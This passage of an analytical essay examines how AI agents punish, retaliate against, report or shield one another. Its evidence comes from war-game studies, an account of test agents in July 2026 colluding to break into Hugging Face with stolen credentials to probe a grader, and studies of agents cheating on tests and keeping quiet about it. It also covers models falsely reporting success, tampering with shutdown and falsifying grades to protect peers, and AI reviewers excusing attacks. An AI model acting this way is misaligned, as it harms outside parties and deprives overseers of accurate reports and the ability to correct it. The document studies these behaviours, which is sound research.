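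Sanctions also lost much of their effect. About 30% of punished players raised their contributions afterwards, compared with 78–89% in an earlier experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that did not allow revenge. In the fixed groups, the average sanction was heavier than in the earlier experiment, so lighter sanctions can't explain the difference there.

In fixed groups, the higher contributions should have earned each member about 3 more tokens per round, but sanctions and revenge used up more than that gain in six of the ten rounds. In nine of the ten rounds, members of reshuffled groups earned less than without punishment.

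Similar experiments with AI agents are hard to find. Agents in Teo's public goods game hardly retaliated, though they may not have known that they had been punished. They also punished high contributors, but this was not revenge, because it appeared in the first round, before they had anything to avenge.

### How one mistaken fine becomes a feud

Nikiforakis allowed one reply per round, so the students could take revenge but could not feud. A feud needs only two agents that always retaliate and one mistake. Suppose two agents share the credit pool, and each fines an overdraw 3 points and answers any fine with an equal one. Neither overdraws, but agent A misreads a usage log:

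1. A fines B 3 points for an overdraw that never happened.
2. B has broken no rule, so it treats the fine as an attack and fines A 3 points.
3. A still has an overdraw on record for B, so it treats B's fine as a second offence and fines B again.
4. B answers that fine too, and the exchange continues.

Both agents follow their rule correctly from the second step on, so neither has a reason to stop. How much the mistake costs depends on how they reply:

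| Reply to a fine | First six fines | Total after six fines | Total if the exchange runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 | No limit |
| Double | 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 189 | No limit |
| Double, but never above 6 | 3, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 33 | No limit |
| Half | 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on | 5.9 | 6 |
| Equal, but forgive one fine in three at random | Varies | 8.2 on average | 9 on average |

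A cap on the size of each fine stops the escalation, but the agents can still keep fining each other in retaliation. The exchange ends only if each fine is smaller than the last or one side chooses not to retaliate.

Forgiving real offences weakens deterrence. If an agent forgives a third of all overdraws, the average fine falls from 3 points to 2, so an overdraw worth 2.5 points becomes profitable. Halving only the fines given in reply to other fines avoids this, because an overdraw still draws the full 3 points. However, an agent can then fine others without cause and lose only half of what it takes from them.

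The agents could also limit replies to one per offence, which would keep the total loss from the mistake to 6 points. But Nikiforakis's game had this limit, and the possibility of a single reply still discouraged punishers.

### Eight nations run by language models

Researchers have mostly studied escalation between language models in simulated international crises. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). It simulated eight invented nations for 14 turns, each run by a copy of the same model. On each turn a nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from disarmament and trade deals to a full nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three scenarios, which began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination of model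 and scenario ten times.

They scored every action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation through 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation and 28 for violence to 60 for nuclear attack. A nation's escalation score for a turn is the sum over its actions. In the scenario with no initial conflict, the results were:

| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear attacks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
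| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 that was not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. All the models built up their armed forces, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any scenario. In one run, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a rival because the rival had acquired nuclear weapons. This resembles the pre-emptive strikes that Maynard Smith and Price expected when a first blow is likely to disable the opponent.

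The escalation score is a poor measure of how dangerous a model's behaviour is. GPT-4 never used violence and Llama-2-Chat sometimes launched nuclear weapons, yet GPT-4 scored more than twice as high because it took about three times as many actions, and fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept because the wording of the prompts probably affected behaviour. They also calculated scores with two other sets of weights, but the percentages of violent and nuclear actions don't depend on the weights and are easier to interpret.

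### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. The models played nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and simultaneously chose an action that could differ from it.

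The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight are concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to where they started. Eleven are non-nuclear, from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The last ten run from a nuclear alert through battlefield strikes to the destruction of cities. Models saw a description of each action but not its numerical value.

| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
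|---|---|---|---|
| Used nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of threatening cities | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose a concession, even when it was losing.

A deadline had just as large an effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost to both other models every time. In games with a fixed last turn, it won 75% of the time, sometimes through a sudden nuclear escalation near the end. Retaliation deters only if there is a later turn to retaliate in, so a known last turn weakens any enforcer that relies on retaliation.

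### Whether the threats deterred or provoked

Payne counted how often the other side chose a less aggressive action on the next turn:

| What one side did | Cases | Opponent de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear step, including alerts | 268 | 25% |
| Used nuclear weapons | 28 | 14% |
| Made an explicit threat of the form "if you do X, I will do Y" | 285 | 27% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 18% for the use of nuclear weapons.) Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The figures support the claim that threats rarely made an opponent back down. They are weaker evidence that threats provoked escalation, because the other 73% of explicit threats include cases where the opponent carried on as before. A threat that prevents an attack may also leave the opponent's behaviour unchanged and so count as a failure here. It would help to know how often models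 de-escalated without being threatened.

Payne attributes successful deterrence to a record of following through, but Claude's record barely made its individual threats more effective. Claude made 34 explicit threats and usually acted at least as aggressively as it had announced, while GPT-5.2 made 241 and often failed to act on them. Claude's threats worked 29% of the time and GPT-5.2's worked 27% of the time. Claude's reputation may still have helped it win games.

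### Prompts, roles and accidents

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that answered a threat with a concession would usually have lost territory. The prompts also encouraged escalation. One scenario warned that allies would defect if a leader backed down, and another stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

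Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same prompts, and that their styles persisted whichever side they played. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, neither side went beyond a nuclear alert in 40 turns. This shows that the prompts did not determine the outcome. But Payne never tested a version in which retreating was safe, so the complete absence of concessions may be largely due to the scenarios. In another crisis game, described in War on the Rocks, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war in the first two rounds, when the players set their own goals.

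The models were also playing characters, which complicates Payne's description of Gemini as a "madman" that cultivated unpredictability. The prompt introduced one of the two leaders as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated those words when explaining its choices. Claude also wrote about its unpredictable reputation when playing the same leader.

A third objection, raised in the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, is that accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars and only ever made actions more aggressive. Whenever a model took a nuclear step, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher, and the opponent could not see that this was a mistake. Payne's paper acknowledges that GPT-5.2 had chosen lesser attacks or threats in both of these wars, but still cites them as evidence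 that GPT-5.2 was willing to go as far as all-out nuclear war.

The accidents were meant to test whether models could explain a mistake, as the two agents in the credit-pool feud would need to do. A state could reveal an accident in its public statement, but some models planned to exploit the misunderstanding instead, for example by letting the opponent keep believing that they were reckless.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models and not about how people would act in a crisis. This is a strong objection to using the games to predict wars, but it matters less for studying how AI agents behave. Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve, and from public statements in which governments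 overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Models don't learn from the more cautious discussions that officials hold in private.

### The same choice without a game

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, removed the opponent and the contest for territory. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios and asked what a state should do in each. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. They recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time and nuclear threats 8–22% of the time, depending on the model.

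Payne's 95% is the share of whole games that included nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues' rates are for single choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two models made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, about 45% of games would include it at least once. The remaining gap could come from the models' reactions to each other, from Payne's rules and prompts, or from differences between model versions.

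Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear threats and use for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The choice of country had a larger effect. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy.

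The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An enforcer this inconsistent would have trouble deterring others, because they could not tell which acts would bring a severe response. Mistaken escalation would also be more likely.

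### Third parties in a conflict

The models in these crises act as parties to the conflict or advisers to a party, not as neutral enforcers. They resemble Retaliators more than the third parties in Zurich, so the results provide little evidence about whether an outsider could stop a fight.

In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, when one nation had invaded another, the six outside nations could have intervened. However, the escalation score doesn't distinguish an attack on an aggressor from any other attack, so we can't tell from it whether intervention helped. Payne's games had only two players. Allies appeared only in the prompt, as an audience, and Payne lists crises with more than two parties as future work.

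Jensen and colleagues come closest to testing third-party enforcement, with 25 scenarios about stopping another state's nuclear programme. All eight models recommended a moderate intervention most often. DeepSeek recommended a strong intervention in 9% of its answers and Claude in less than 1%. Claude recommended no intervention in 48%. But every prompt added that the situation threatened the intervening state's survival, so that state had a direct stake in the outcome. The models also answered only a single question, so the study doesn't show whether the target would have complied or retaliated.

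The forum post on Payne's study proposes a narrower third-party role, in which an AI system could veto a human decision to escalate but could never start or escalate a conflict itself. Such a system has not been tested, and although it could not join a feud, it could block a justified response by mistake.

Nikiforakis concluded that many groups need a formal, independent enforcer, but did not test one. An enforcer that its targets could not punish would have ended the credit-pool feud after the first mistaken fine, and B would have lost 3 points. But B would have no defence if the enforcer kept misreading the log. B would need a way to get a mistaken fine cancelled, such as an appeal to someone who can check the log, without gaining the power to fine the enforcer.

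## Agents among rule-breaking peers: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of them had the job of policing the others, so the incident is evidence of what agents do about rule-breaking peers without being asked.

The two main accounts of the break-in are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's own version, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For its investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

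The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and bring back a "flag", a string that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used a shared service as an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

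Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. They soon worked out the flags by other means, but believed that the program grading them would check how they had done it. METR inferred that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, rather than to steal answers. An AI system judged that, of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these judgments closely.

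### Cooperation without punishment

METR noticed no free riding on the board. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had little working budget left or that expected to fail anyway, so many volunteers gave up very little. But one agent with a very large remaining budget also agreed to sacrifice its run after others urged it to.

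The agents also made rules for each other. An agent could ask the rest to hold off, veto a plan or declare itself the owner of a shared file. Many complied, including one that kept respecting a hold after noticing that others were violating it. METR describes no penalty for ignoring these requests, and some agents ignored them. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when no veto came.

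The agents' cooperation harmed Hugging Face, so it was collusion, as when sellers jointly keep prices high, but apparently no threat of retaliation sustained it. Training may explain why. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company trains models to work in teams through a collaboration tool. Some had learned to use improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and training then reinforced the habit. Agents with a different training history might have free-ridden much more.

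### Who objected, and what followed

Some agents did object:

| What the agent did | What followed |
|---|---|
| Judged the attack malicious | It stayed out |
| Asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner for access | Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the plan |
| Doubted whether it should run unauthorized code at Hugging Face | Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it continued |
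| Decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines | It kept using credentials it had no right to use |
| Complained that another agent's jobs were blocking its own | The other agent had already ignored requests to pause |
| Saw a private key in some logs and asked the board for urgent containment | METR gives no outcome |

The agent that vetoed the email, known as 38148c, also found the first working Hugging Face credentials. It enforced a rule against misleading a stranger while helping to break a more serious rule.

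OpenAI also mentions agents that took "destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data". These actions would be the closest the incident came to third-party enforcement, but OpenAI doesn't describe them or their effect. In the message it quotes as an example, an agent only declines to take part.

The number of agents that refused is unclear, because METR describes one that stayed out entirely and OpenAI quotes others without giving a total. Refusal was rare among agents that already used the board. METR counted 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

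The record on reporting is clearer, because METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. Some thought reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach a human and didn't look for one. A few raised their concern on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

Even a report might not have stopped the attack. On June 27, almost two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

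The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale without permission and that very few of these agents resisted, but it can't show how assigned enforcers would have behaved. An agent told to watch the board and given a person to report to would have had neither of the excuses METR found. It also would have had no test of its own to pass, so it would have had less to gain from the others' cheating.

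### Reporting a cheating teammate

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, November 2026) describes an experiment that gave agents an easy way to report. Each team had three agents running the same model and a scripted fourth member. Each agent had a coding task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. In a third of the 420 teams, the scripted member announced that it had cheated and that everyone does it. In another third, it announced that it had left the contradictory test failing and explained this in its report. In the rest, it said nothing.

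Every agent had to write a final report to the user, so it could report its teammate's cheating by adding a sentence. About 30% of agents did. The two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 90% of their reports, and the other five models in only about 6%. (One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the teammate's message and so had nothing to report.) Most of these models stayed silent even though they had a channel for reporting, so the lack of one may not fully explain the silence in July. Telling agents that a human auditor read the team chat made no reliable difference, since 31% reported the cheating when told this and 29% when not.

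The Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. Models that cheat may be less inclined to report cheating, but there were only two honest models, both from Anthropic, so some other feature of their training could explain the difference.

Hardly any agent confronted the cheating teammate. Two Claude Opus agents urged it to tell its user, and the others that disapproved said so only in their reports. What the teammate said still affected whether agents cheated. Among DeepSeek agents, 78% cheated when the teammate said nothing, 98% after it admitted cheating and 45% after it described acting honestly. Some called cheating "the team norm", much as the agents in July pointed to their peers. An agent that openly follows a rule may therefore reduce cheating as an enforcer would, but without punishing anyone.

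Reporting becomes riskier once it has consequences. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other for breaking rules, and a report removed its target from the game. Half the agents ran on a version of a Qwen model that followed the rules fairly well. The other half ran on a version trained on bad advice and insecure code, which made it misbehave in other areas too. In simulated markets for advertising and chatbots, the misaligned agents filed false reports against competitors, and well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the misaligned ones. In a shared fishery, where overfishing hurts everybody, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate.

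Ye and Steinhardt's most dependable remedy was to have a small model check reports and to give each agent a reliability score:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that proved valid, f is the number that proved false, and k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at 0.67, just enough for its report to trigger a check. With k = 3, one false report lowers the score to 0.33 and a second to 0.17, so the agent's next report has no effect until other agents report the same target. This design came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. It still depends on the checker, which Ye and Steinhardt did not test against agents trying to deceive it.

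The closest test of an assigned enforcer is *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, in which one model had authority over another that refused to comply. Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor pretended the work was done. All the others made threats, and Grok and Gemini also reported false success to the humans in charge. The subordinate was refusing an order, not breaking a rule that protects others, but an enforcer that invents results would be just as harmful in either case.

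### Shielding other models

Models sometimes protect one another actively. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, gave models tasks that would get another model shut down. All eight models tested acted to protect the other model, for example by making deliberate errors, disabling the shutdown process or copying the other model's files to safety. In one version, the model had to grade its peer. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), it sometimes pretended to grade accurately when it thought humans were watching, and falsified the scores when it thought they were not. Song told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting the peer.

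Particle.news' *Study Finds Leading AI Models Defy Orders to Protect Peer Systems* reports one of the highest rates, 99.7%, for Gemini 3 Flash tampering with the shutdown of a friendly peer. But a replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found that models protected AI peers no more strongly than they protected humans, and that the rates shifted with how much reasoning the models did. This looks more like a general reluctance to do harm than loyalty among AI systems. The peers also faced shutdown rather than punishment for misconduct. Still, an enforcer with the same reluctance might let offenders off, even if it felt no loyalty to them.

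The evidence that agents are loyal to their own model is weaker. In *Why did my model do that?*, DeepSeek-R1 was deceptive in 46.9% of runs when a "previous instance" had done some tampering, and in 7.4% when a whistleblowing developer had done it. No other model in the study showed such a drop, and R1's behaviour also depended on how the earlier instance had worded its message, so this is not a general tendency of models to cover for their own copies.

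### An enforcer built from the same model

METR's investigation happened to include something close to such an enforcer. Its researchers could not read transcripts that ran to millions of words each, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

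In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label. The first GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR did not catch either reviewer lying, but was not confident it would have noticed. METR reports no comparison with another developer's model, so the leniency could be a weakness of AI reviewers in general.

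A second enforcer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two enforcers misses 20% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same violation 4% of the time. If they run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, both miss it 20% of the time. In July, hundreds of agents made the same mistake. They believed OpenAI's grader checked how they had obtained their flags, and they attacked Hugging Face to get around that check. The grader made no such check, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags.

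A separate danger is that an enforcer with the same aims as the offenders may accept their excuses. Agents running on the same model don't necessarily share aims, however. In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, misaligned agents reported violations accurately although half the population shared their model, presumably because overfishing left them fewer fish. In the July break-in, no agent lost anything when another cheated, and each could hope to use what the others discovered. Giving an enforcer a reason to want the rule kept may matter as much as running it on a different model from the agents it polices.

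Messages could also persuade an enforcer to join the rule-breaking. METR's researchers noticed that agents understood very terse posts from one another, perhaps because they were copies of the same model with similar tasks. That would help an enforcer of the same model follow the others' plans, but it would have to read the same appeals that persuaded so many agents. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents on the board began to sign messages cryptographically. A signature can prove who sent an order but not that the sender had the right to give it. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

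OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which should make it harder to talk an enforcer out of a sanction. The agents it watches would need the same training and some way to recognize that the enforcer's orders are authorized.
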